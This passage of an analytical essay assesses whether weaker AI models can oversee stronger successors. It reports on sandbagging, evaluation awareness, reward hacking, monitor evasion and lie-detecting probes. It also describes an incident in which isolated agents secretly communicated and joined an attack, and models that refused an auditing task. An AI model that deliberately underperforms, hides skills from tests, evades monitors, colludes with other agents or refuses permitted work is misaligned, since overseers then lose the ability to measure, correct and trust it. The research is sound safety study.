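Even the strongest models in these experiments predate most of the systems that a developer would want to oversee. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) later used the framework to study deception between mismatched models in negotiations. Other studies test some of the underlying ideas on newer systems.

The largest of these concerns ordinary games. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe a tournament run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science competition site, in which 39 models played ten games ranging from chess to poker and bargaining. Each model has an Elo rating for every game it played and one overall rating that gives the ten games equal weight. The ratings make it possible to follow one developer's models from release to release. These are the changes for Anthropic's Opus line, calculated from the published ratings:

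| Step | Overall | Chess | Checkers | Lines of Action | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | −25 | +234 | +61 | −380 | +16 |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | +56 | +338 | +129 | +405 | −16 |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | +70 | +71 | +88 | +417 | −20 |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | −22 | +284 | −53 | −214 | +82 |

Lines of Action is a board game in which players try to gather their pieces into one connected group. Based on the overall ratings, Opus 4.8 should beat Opus 5 about 40% of the time, but based on the Lines of Action ratings, it should win only about 8%. These gaps between real models from successive releases are close to those in the made-up example, which had a 100-point gap overall and a 400-point gap on the task.

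Scale explains part of the contrast. Chess ratings span about 1,650 points across the 39 models and overall ratings only about 350, so a typical step in overall rating usually corresponds to a larger one in chess, which is what a slope above 1 means. But scale can't explain why Opus 4.7 gained 234 points in chess and lost 380 in Lines of Action while its overall rating barely moved. It also can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 points behind Opus 5 overall, is 442 points ahead of it in chess and 284 behind in checkers. Gemini 4 Carbon, the highest-rated model overall, comes last in one of the ten games.

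These changes suggest that a small overall gap does not imply a small gap at every task, though some of them may reflect effort as much as ability. In Lines of Action, Opus 5.5 generated only about a fifth as much text per turn as Opus 5 did. The games are also not oversight tasks, and skill at connecting pieces on a board has no obvious bearing on whether a model can audit code. Ratings changed much less from one release to the next in the bargaining game, which involves reading an opponent who keeps their preferences private.

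Social skill may still vary separately from general capability. *SocialArena* (2026) ranked 15 models by having people judge them in pairs, and some models ranked well below others with similar scores on science and coding benchmarks. Mafia and Wargames both depend on persuasion, so this weakens the case for using a general score to predict performance in them. However, the examples compare models from different developers or with different designs, not the successive releases that would make up a chain of overseers.

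Some evidence on the slopes comes from outside games. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) used monitors of three sizes to catch models that had learned to cheat on maths problems. Larger monitors caught more, and stronger cheats were harder to catch, so both slopes were positive, as in Mafia.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closer to testing one link in a chain of overseers. A stronger model answers a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argues for its answer. In the debate version, a second copy of the stronger model acts as a critic and may agree or disagree. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is right. The experiment measures how much the critic improves the weaker model's judgement.

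In one of the five pairings, Opus 4.5 judges Opus 4.6, its immediate successor, which is only five ECI points ahead. But the gap on the logic puzzles was large, as Opus 4.6 could solve 60.5% of them and Opus 4.5 only 28.8%. Adding the critic still raised the judge's score by 15.7 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. An overseer can apparently be useful on problems it would usually fail to solve itself.

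The size of a gap can be a poor guide to how much a critic helps a judge, as two of the programming pairings show. A larger Qwen model solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than its judge, and a larger gpt-oss model solved 8.7 points more than its judge. The critic improved the Qwen judge's score by 14.0 points, or by 7.3 with a simpler prompt, but made no measurable difference to the gpt-oss judge's score.

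Elasky and colleagues trace the difference to two skills. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. The gpt-oss critic was no better at this than its judge, and the judge was less careful when it had a critic to read. In the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the judge had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one.

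They sensibly suggest that developers measure both skills before relying on a critic. Because they tested only five pairings, they treat the explanation as a hypothesis. Each model in the experiment also argued for the answer it had settled on, so the judges had to deal with a stronger model's honest mistakes but never with a flaw it was trying to hide.

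## Whether new abilities arrive abruptly and can be foreseen

Elasky and colleagues could measure the gap on their logic puzzles because both models already existed. A developer planning the next model in a chain of overseers has to estimate the gap before that model exists. This is much harder if some skills go from almost nothing to substantial in a single step, as they do at the threshold in Engels and colleagues' model.

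### The debate over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of emergent abilities, meaning ones that smaller models lacked and larger models had. On simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored close to zero, while larger versions did clearly better than chance, starting at 13 billion. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion.

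Experts can easily misread a model's failure. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers thought the architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google later got above-chance results with PaLM, which had a similar design but was much larger.

Model size doesn't reliably predict new abilities either. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA performed near chance, possibly because Google had trained it on better data. A developer therefore can't assume a model is too small to have a skill just because earlier models of that size lacked it.

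In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. More than 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, used one of two all-or-nothing scores. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely. When GPT-3 models add four-digit numbers, the share of exactly correct sums rises sharply with model size, but the number of wrong digits falls steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues also wrote more test questions and found that even the small models got some sums exactly right, which earlier tests had too few questions to show.

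Stanford's AI institute, HAI, presented this as a reason to worry less about unpredictable abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought it didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and found it incomplete. On six of their tasks, a smoother measure improved in small models while the usual score stayed flat, but they couldn't use it to predict the model size at which the usual score would start to rise sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

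Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish sharpness from unpredictability. The gains that endanger a chain of overseers are the ones nobody predicts, because when developers see a sharp gain coming, they can prepare for it or take a smaller step.

### Fifty steps in a row

The scoring argument applies to any task in which every step must be right, like AISI's 32-step network attack. Take a task with 50 steps. If a model gets each one right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability p<sup>50</sup>:

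| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing the task | Chance of no successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.001% | 99.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.99 | 60.5% | Almost zero |

Accuracy per step rises smoothly, but the completion rate barely moves at first and then leaps. A developer who ran 100 attempts with the second model would more likely than not see no successes at all, and might conclude that it couldn't do the task. (Real steps aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge for the digits of a sum.)

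The jump is a mirage in the sense that nothing strange has happened inside the model. But the harm may come only from completing the whole task. For example, a successor that gets 45 of the 50 steps of an escape right hasn't escaped. If the overseer has a 0.95 chance of getting each step right and its successor has a 0.99 chance, they are four percentage points apart on each step but 53 points apart on the whole task. If the task is an attack, the gap on the whole task is the one that matters.

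The smooth measure can still give warning. A developer who knew that the attack took 50 steps, and that accuracy per step was on course for 0.99, could forecast the 60.5% success rate before any model had reached it. But the developer has to know in advance which measure to watch. This is easy for addition, where every digit has a right answer, but it is much less clear what the steps are in hiding a flaw from a code reviewer, or how to score them. Schaeffer and colleagues' study used smooth measures to explain jumps that other researchers had already reported.

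Long tasks can also help the overseer. If an attack takes 50 steps and the overseer has a 5% chance of noticing something wrong at each one, it has a 92% chance of noticing at least once. This again assumes independence, and the extra steps help only if false alarms are much rarer than correct detections. An overseer that raised a false alarm at 5% of harmless steps would flag 92% of harmless 50-step projects too.

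### Forecasting a skill before it appears

Developers routinely forecast a large model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, from the losses of smaller models. Its skill at each task is harder to forecast. Shah and colleagues cited Gadre and colleagues' very accurate forecast of average error over 17 tasks as evidence that progress is predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) revisited that research and examined 46 tasks individually. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, performance was noisy, rose and fell, got worse, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising sharply.

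So the average across tasks can be predictable even when most of the individual tasks aren't. This is a problem for the small-gap premise, because a good forecast of overall ability may not help much in predicting the one skill an overseer needs to worry about.

Not all of the 28 tasks showed abrupt gains, and some of the irregularity may come from how the experiments were run. On one set of common-sense questions, Gadre and colleagues found that performance rose and fell, while another group, using more answer choices, found that it improved smoothly. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods might make such forecasts reliable.

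Two studies from 2026 are more encouraging. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, found that different models acquire skills in much the same order during pretraining, with an average correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. Models usually learned tasks that combine several skills after they had learned the individual skills. The researchers also used the models' internal representations to predict how performance on simple combined tasks would develop, without testing the models on those tasks. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation.

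This suggests tracking the component skills of a dangerous ability before the full ability appears. A developer worried about a model hiding flaws in its work could separately measure how well it writes working exploits and how well it predicts what a reviewer will check. But Liu and colleagues' combined tasks were simple, and there is no agreed list of the skills that make up deception.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, start from the idea that a model may recognise a good solution before it can produce one. They measure how well the model predicts each successive token (a word or part of a word) in a solution written by an expert, for example by recording how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five predictions. They used early measurements to forecast accuracy later in training, after up to 18 times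 as much computing power, with about half the error of existing methods.

Their results also show how hard it is to choose the right smooth measure. They tried 80 measures on 18 models and six benchmarks. Even the best single measure, chosen using the benchmark results themselves, had an average rank correlation of only 0.62 with those results. In a fairer test, they learned a combination of measures from some benchmarks and applied it to others. It reached 0.81, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss on web text.

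A security team could try this on a skill that matters for oversight by writing a well-hidden back door and checking how closely each new model predicts it. That might warn the team about methods it already knows, but not about one that no expert has thought of. Patel and colleagues tested the approach on maths, science, professional knowledge and programming, so it is only a guess that it would work for deception.

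### Jumps within one training run

A jump in ability between two models of different sizes doesn't show that either model learned the skill suddenly. To find that out, researchers have to follow one model through training. The classic example of sudden learning is grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples, does no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets the new ones right.

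*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes this as a long plateau followed by an abrupt internal reorganisation, which can't be detected from training loss alone. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers have also seen grokking in the pretraining of large language models, with different capabilities making the change at different times. Many small jumps at different times would average out, which might help to explain how overall ability can rise smoothly while single skills jump.

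The clearest recent example comes from reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily for reasoning and coding. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on puzzles adapted from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots. They invented a new programming language for the puzzles so that the model couldn't have seen solutions before. The training went like this:

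1. Before training, the model solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.
2. Rewarding only complete solutions got nowhere, because the model never produced one to learn from.
3. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. The model improved, but its partial-credit score levelled off after about 100 training steps, and it still solved fewer than one puzzle in 10,000.
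4. Starting from a model warmed up with partial credit, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%. Then it shot up, and by the end of training the model solved nearly all of the test puzzles.

This is harder to dismiss as a product of scoring. Complete solutions are an all-or-nothing measure, but scores for partial credit, the obvious smoother alternative, plateaued and gave little sign of the change that followed. Another measure might have given more warning, such as Patel and colleagues' method, which could have tracked how well the model predicted a correct program.

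It was a small model learning one family of puzzles, though Sun and colleagues report similar jumps with other models and problems. They were also trying to teach this skill and graded every attempt. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, which gave them 768 results, so they could hardly have missed the change. If a model became good at deception while learning to do something else, its developer would have no such record unless someone had decided to test for deception.

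### Six months of ARC-AGI-3

The sharpest recent rise on a public test is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Each game was solved on first sight by at least two people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI score was 0.50% when the foundation released the test in March 2026.

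Later scores come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All are for the Standard harness, the common software set-up that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different developers:

| Model | Model released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 1.5% |
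| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The best score therefore rose from almost nothing to well over half in less than six months. The test's builders had expected that AI would still need more moves than people even after it learned to solve the games. But with a different set-up, Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of levels.

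The step from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is the most relevant to a chain of overseers, since a developer might well use Opus 4.8 to oversee Opus 5. Opus 5 is only 3.9 points ahead on the ECI, or a little over three months of progress at the usual pace, but its ARC-AGI-3 score is twenty times as high. The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 was well behind Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, although it is slightly ahead on the ECI. ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability to work out how an unfamiliar system behaves and how to win in it, which is plausibly also part of evading an overseer.

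The scoring exaggerates the rise somewhat. ARC Prize squares a model's efficiency, so a model that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline on a level gets 25% for it, where a simple ratio would give 50%. It also stops a model once it has used about five times as many moves as a person. But finishing a level just inside that limit still earns about 4%, so the early models, which scored around 1%, hardly finished anything. ARC Prize describes the newest models' behaviour as "binary-like", meaning that once a model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize also reworded its instructions after March to invite models to carry notes forward, so the first score isn't strictly comparable with the later ones.

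A bigger complication is that the score depends heavily on the set-up. On the Standard harness, Astra scored anywhere from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on its reasoning-effort setting. On a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored up to 99.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8% in the official test, but The Decoder reports that OpenAI ran the model with its own settings and claimed a higher score than Opus 5's. The most extreme case is Opus 4.6, which scored 0.0% on one public game by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers had written for games of this kind. On another game, the same software made no difference.

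An ability can seem to appear suddenly, without further training, when somebody finds a better way to use an existing model. An overseer that tested its successor only with a less effective method would badly underestimate it.

The series can't show whether any of these models learned the skill suddenly, because it compares finished models from two companies and ARC Prize hasn't published scores from partway through their training. Opus 5's score might have risen from 1.5% to 30% in an afternoon or gradually during training. Its developer may also have trained it on similar games. ARC Prize suspects that this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of the test, although it designed the private games in the new version to differ from the public ones.

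### Testing a model while it trains

Developers can save copies of a model throughout training, called checkpoints, and test each one, so they may see a more gradual rise in ability where the public sees a jump between two released models. In the 50-step example, checkpoints at 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98 accuracy per step would complete the task 13%, 22% and 36% of the time. The developer would see four smaller rises, the largest of them 24 points, instead of one jump from 7.7% to 60.5%.

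This is the best reply to the worry about abrupt abilities, and it would work well for a skill that rises like that one. But it doesn't make the final successor weaker. To narrow the gap, the developer has to stop at one of the checkpoints, finish training it, establish that it is trustworthy and use it as the next overseer. That adds another link to the chain of overseers, which could also fail.

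The tests also have to be frequent. If Sun and colleagues had tested their model only every 100 steps after the switch to full solutions, they would have seen four results in a row below 1% before the rise began. With more frequent tests, they would have seen the rise as it happened, but they might not have been able to predict it. Frequent testing mainly limits how long a new skill goes unnoticed, so the developer needs to keep the model contained between tests.

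Frequent testing takes money and time. One run of Astra on the private ARC-AGI-3 games in the Standard harness cost between $26,000 and $50,000. A large developer can afford that for many checkpoints, but it would need to test many skills besides puzzle games. Time may be scarcer than money. Even though Opus 5 was a finished model, ARC Prize ran it on ARC-AGI-3 at only one level of reasoning effort because the testing window was short.

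More importantly, they have to be the right tests. A developer won't find a skill at any checkpoint unless it tests for it, and it needs enough attempts to see the skill while it is still rare. A model that completes a task 0.5% of the time needs about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Even a true success rate of zero isn't very reassuring, since Sun and colleagues' model started there. The developer should also give each checkpoint the tools and settings it would have in use, or it may repeat the mistake of judging Opus 4.6 by its 0.0% result.

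Finally, the model must not hide the skill. If a checkpoint can recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, testing it more often will only produce more low scores. Starting early helps, because a model at the beginning of training can't yet do either. Patel and colleagues' method might also help, because the model only has to read a solution and can't fail on purpose by writing a bad one. But a capable enough model might learn to disguise its predictions, and they didn't test the method on models that were trying to hide anything.

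## Whether deception improves faster than detection

Deception differs from the other skills in an uneven profile because a model can use it to distort the measurement of any skill, by deliberately doing badly on the test. A few games will reveal that a successor is unexpectedly good at chess, but if it is unexpectedly good at deception, the tests may make it look honest and understate its other skills.

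For example, suppose a successor is 300 Elo points ahead of its overseer at finding flaws in software. If it tries its best, it wins 85% of their contests, and its developers know they need a stronger overseer or a smaller step. If it deliberately loses enough contests to win only 55%, the results imply a gap of about 35 points. The developers might then promote it, believing that the gap was small.

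A chain of overseers can cope with successors that get better at deception if the overseers' ability to detect it improves at least as fast. Engels and colleagues found no general answer in their games, since overseers improved faster in Mafia but their opponents improved faster in Backdoor Code.

### Being able to deceive and being inclined to

A model may be able to deceive its overseer but never do so. The small-gap premise is about ability, but a large gap would do little harm if the successor had no inclination to deceive. To measure ability, researchers tell a model to deceive somebody or give it a role in a game that requires deception. To measure inclination, they leave the model free to choose and watch what it does. Most of the experiments below measure ability, so they don't show how often a model would deceive anyone unprompted.

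A model's inclination to deceive is harder to measure because an overseer can count only the deception it detects. Suppose an overseer catches one model deceiving people in two tasks out of 1,000 and its successor in only one. The successor may deceive people half as often, or it may deceive them just as often and get caught half as often.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The drop could reflect better behaviour or misbehaviour that is harder to spot. Better behaviour seems likelier, because OpenAI saw Astra evade monitors mainly when told to try, and other alignment tests also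 favoured Astra. But if later models keep getting better at evasion, a fall in flags will become weaker evidence of better behaviour.

### Separate ratings for lying and catching lies

The most direct evidence that deception is improving faster than detection comes from *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), which had 18 models play a text version of the party game of that name. Each game has seven players, all AI models. Two are impostors, who try to kill the others without giving themselves away, and five are crewmates, who try to finish a list of tasks and vote out the impostors. The models received the rules but no suggestions about how to deceive. Over 2,054 games, each model earned one Elo rating as an impostor and another as a crewmate.

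Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much better impostors than the other models, but only about as good as smaller and older models when playing as crewmates. Deception ratings spanned roughly 300 points, while detection ratings spanned only about 150. In a separate set of 400 games between Llama 3.3 and the much smaller Phi-4, Llama 3.3 did better as an impostor and Phi-4 did better as a crewmate.

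If this pattern held along a chain, each successor would be better at lying than the last, but its overseer would be hardly any better at catching lies than the previous overseer. The chance of catching a lie would therefore fall at each step.

The design of the game may explain some of this pattern, however. There are two impostors and five crewmates, so replacing one crewmate with a much better detective changes the result less than replacing one impostor with a much better liar. That would narrow the spread of detection ratings even if models differed as much in detection as in deception. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, without catching anybody. Engels and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Mafia, a very similar game, at about the same time, so the result is weak evidence about deception in general.

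Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, state the critics' hypothesis that deception scales more quickly than detection. They ran 100 games of Werewolf, another relative of Mafia, and the werewolves won 70. But they asked how often models deceive, how well they detect deception and how both change during a game, so the study doesn't test whether one skill improves faster than the other as models get stronger. Its figures should also be treated with caution, because the abstract describes 7,320 statements and the results section describes 324. Its most useful finding is about false alarms. The other players were more suspicious of the Doctor, an honest role that often has reason to be guarded, than of the werewolves.

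Other evidence suggests that both skills improve. *Caught in the Act* (2025) asked models of different sizes to write deceptive arguments. A classifier labelled 66.5% of the responses from a model with 1.5 billion parameters as deceptive, and 79.2% of those from one with 14 billion. GPT-4o was also 10% to 20% more accurate at detecting deception than the smaller GPT-4o-mini in most scenarios. Its lead shrank when reasoning models had written the arguments, which slightly supports the critics.

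### A small monitor watching larger models

In a chain of overseers, a weaker model has to detect any deception by a stronger one. *Thinking Out Loud* tests a rather extreme version of this. AI models play the seller of a used car with a failing transmission, which would cost about $6,000 to repair, and their instructions tell them to keep the fault secret. A monitor with 2 billion parameters reads the seller's private reasoning and messages, and warns the buyer if it notices deception. One of the sellers has 235 billion parameters.

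The monitor raised 179 alerts in 100 negotiations when the seller was a model of its own small size, but only 83 to 108 when the seller was the 235-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that larger models may be better at hiding what they are doing. When they checked 20 alerts for each seller by hand, 13 were correct for the smallest seller and 18 for the 235-billion-parameter one. At those rates, about 116 of the alerts for the smallest seller would be correct, compared with 75 to 97 for the larger one, so false alarms account for much of the difference in totals. Nobody checked the messages that the monitor didn't flag, so how much deception it missed is unknown.

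The warnings did help. A 27-billion-parameter buyer facing the largest Qwen seller walked away from about 8% of negotiations without the monitor and 41% with it. But even when warned that the same seller was hiding something, the smallest buyer walked away less than half the time and often bought the car. An overseer in a chain could also raise a correct alarm that has no effect, if the successor persuades the people who receive it to ignore it.

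Telling the seller about the monitor didn't deter it. Alerts rose from 103 to 109 per 100 negotiations, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Recovering a skill that a model is hiding

Overseers can sometimes stop a deception without detecting it. In a 2026 study described in The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, Ryd and colleagues examined whether a weak supervisor could train a stronger model to stop sandbagging.

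A red team trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to underperform when instructed to. It then gave plausible but wrong answers up to 90% of the time. A blue team tried to recover the model's real ability on Olympiad maths, science questions and programming problems. It had only ten verified answers and a weaker supervisor, either GPT-4o-mini or the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B. The red team knew the blue team's methods in full and could prepare the model to resist them.

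The blue team used imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from grades on its own answers. The results show how much of the model's honest performance each method recovered:

| Training method | Source of guidance | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | GPT-4o-mini | 85–94% |
| Imitation | Llama 3.1-8B | 40% in maths |
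| Imitation | Ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning | Weaker supervisor | Almost nothing in maths |
| Reinforcement learning | Ten verified answers | Failed |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Weaker supervisor, including Llama 3.1-8B | 88–99% |

Reinforcement learning failed at first for two reasons. When a weaker supervisor gave the grades, the model learned to write convincing wrong answers, which raised its grades but not its accuracy. When the grades came from the ten verified answers, the model never produced a correct answer, so there was nothing to reward. Imitation got the model to answer correctly some of the time, and reinforcement learning could then reward those answers, which produced the rest of the improvement.

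This result strongly supports the case for the chain. Llama 3.1-8B is far weaker than gpt-oss-120b, a much larger gap than the premise allows, yet the combined method recovered nearly everything. The supervisor didn't have to recognise the sandbagging or understand the harder problems. The ten verified answers also worked surprisingly well by themselves, which supports giving an overseer a few answers it can be sure of.

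Critics can point to the reinforcement learning results, in which training with a weak overseer made the model better at deceiving. The method is widely used and relies most heavily on the overseer's judgement.

The result is also hard to apply to a new successor. Ryd and colleagues could calculate the share of performance recovered because they knew how well gpt-oss-120b performed before the red team trained it to sandbag. A developer with a new successor has no such figure. If training brought out only 40% of the successor's ability in maths, the developer would see the model improve and then level off, and might reasonably conclude that it had reached its limit.

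The sandbagging was also artificial. The red team added it with narrow training, so it may have been shallower than a habit a model developed by itself. The tasks were also short, with a single step. In a long research project, a model would have many more chances to do slightly worse than it could, and an overseer would find it harder to tell sabotage from an honest mistake.

### Whether the model knows it is in a test

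The combined method worked because the model couldn't tell training from real use. When Ryd and colleagues made the two distinguishable, recovery with Llama 3.1-8B as supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in maths and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, imitation reduced the sandbagging but reinforcement learning then partly restored it, because the model learned to answer correctly in training while keeping the ability to sandbag afterwards.

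Much therefore depends on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that measured evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental OpenAI training run. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model's output so often mentioned being in a test.

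Whether awareness rises steadily as models grow is less clear. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that awareness follows a power law in model size across four families of models, which would let developers forecast it. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested that claim on 11 models in three families and rejected it. In two of the families, the internal signal of awareness either went up and down as models grew or was weaker in larger models. Developers probably can't rely on a simple formula to predict the next model's awareness.

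More frequent testing doesn't help if the successor recognises every test, but developers can build tests from real work, as OpenAI did with its coding tasks. They can also look for signs of awareness inside the model. All six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* represented test prompts and ordinary prompts differently. A simple detector using these internal differences scored a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is modest, but the method doesn't depend on the model reporting that it recognises a test.

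### When penalties produce cleverer cheating

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave three public lectures on the risk of an AI takeover, in which he warned that penalties can teach a model to cheat more cleverly. He and the host, Rob Wiblin, published them with an introduction in which Wiblin summarises the wider argument that models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores.

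Developers can penalise only the cheating that somebody catches. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its tasks, and developers penalise the 80% of those cases that its overseer spots. If the model gives up the kinds of cheating that get penalised, its real rate of cheating falls to 2%. If it switches to kinds that the overseer misses, the real rate stays at 10%. The detected rate falls from 8% to zero either way, so the developers can't tell which has happened.

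Christiano claims that this happens sometimes, so penalties could still do more good than harm. Ryd and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs support the general idea, since training on a weak supervisor's grades led to more convincing wrong answers. If that is typical, deception could improve faster than detection even when neither model is naturally very good at deception.

One remedy is to keep a second detector out of training and use it only to check the result. If it still finds cheating after the first detector no longer finds any, the developers know that the model has switched methods. A specialised overseer of the kind Steinhardt proposes could serve as the second detector. But if developers retrain a model again and again until the second detector finds nothing, they may end up with a model that gets past both.

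Christiano calls the available fixes "promising but partial" and thinks developers may need to slow down or stop. He estimates roughly a 50% chance of a takeover if developers build AI as fast and as easily as possible, but says that any such number is a subjective opinion.

### Using AI auditors in a real investigation

In August 2026, people investigating an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to rely on AI auditors. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done. They had about 1,300 transcripts, often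 millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

The investigators call these AI agents "often-unreliable". The agents often accepted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and they made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. The investigators think a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But they also say they couldn't have done the work in the time available without AI.

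The investigators couldn't rule out deception by their own auditors either. One auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also among the models in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have. The three of them couldn't read the evidence themselves, so they had to decide how far to trust a model's account of it. Promoting a model in a chain of overseers poses the same problem on a larger scale.

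The case doesn't show deception defeating detection. The transcripts contained the agents' private reasoning, which was often very frank, and the investigators could reconstruct much of what had happened. The auditors' known failings were mostly poor judgement and carelessness. An overseer with those failings could miss a lot even if its successor lied clumsily.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how well such auditors work on agent transcripts that METR's human reviewers had labelled. The best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating to get a better score) and about 80% of the sandbagging while wrongly flagging 5% of innocent transcripts. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to do the task. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have prevented the refusals, but a developer would want to know about them before relying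 on either model as an overseer.

Whether 80% is good enough depends on what the developer needs to find out. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves sandbagging, and an auditor with these error rates reads 100,000 runs. It catches 80 of the 100 sandbagging runs but also flags about 5,000 others, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable where developers must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

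The decision to promote a successor depends partly on how often it misbehaves, and an overseer can detect frequent misbehaviour without knowing which of its flags are correct. If a model sandbags in 10% of its runs, the same auditor will flag about 125 runs in every 1,000, compared with 50 for an honest model. To make that comparison, the developers need to know how often the auditor flags an honest model of the same kind. But if the successor misbehaves in only one run in 1,000, the expected number of flags rises from 50 to about 51, which is too small a difference to notice, so a model that waits for one important opportunity to misbehave would pass.

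### Detectors that read the model's internal states

The detectors described so far used only text. Developers can also use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise when a model states something it believes to be false. They used 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained such falsehoods.

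They then tested the probes on AI agents doing long computer tasks. Some agents had secret instructions to also do something the user hadn't asked for. At each step, the researchers asked the agent whether it had done anything like that, filled in its answer once as "yes" and once as "no", and compared the probe's readings. They report the results as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad case higher than a random innocent one. The best probe scored 98.7% on one set of tasks and 98.0% on another, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best monitors that read only the agents' actions.

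That is a narrow margin, and the monitors were at a disadvantage because they couldn't read the agents' reasoning. But the probes took far less compute to run, and they worked better on larger models, a pattern *Caught in the Act* also found. If this pattern continues, it is a serious objection to the claim that deception will improve faster than detection. A probe gets its information from the successor itself, so a stronger successor may be easier to read even when its overseer has hardly improved.

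Probes can also catch lies that no reader could detect from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, though only one was telling the truth. The transcripts had the same form. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. An earlier group had found probes ineffective in this setting, so much of the improvement may come from better training data and a better design.

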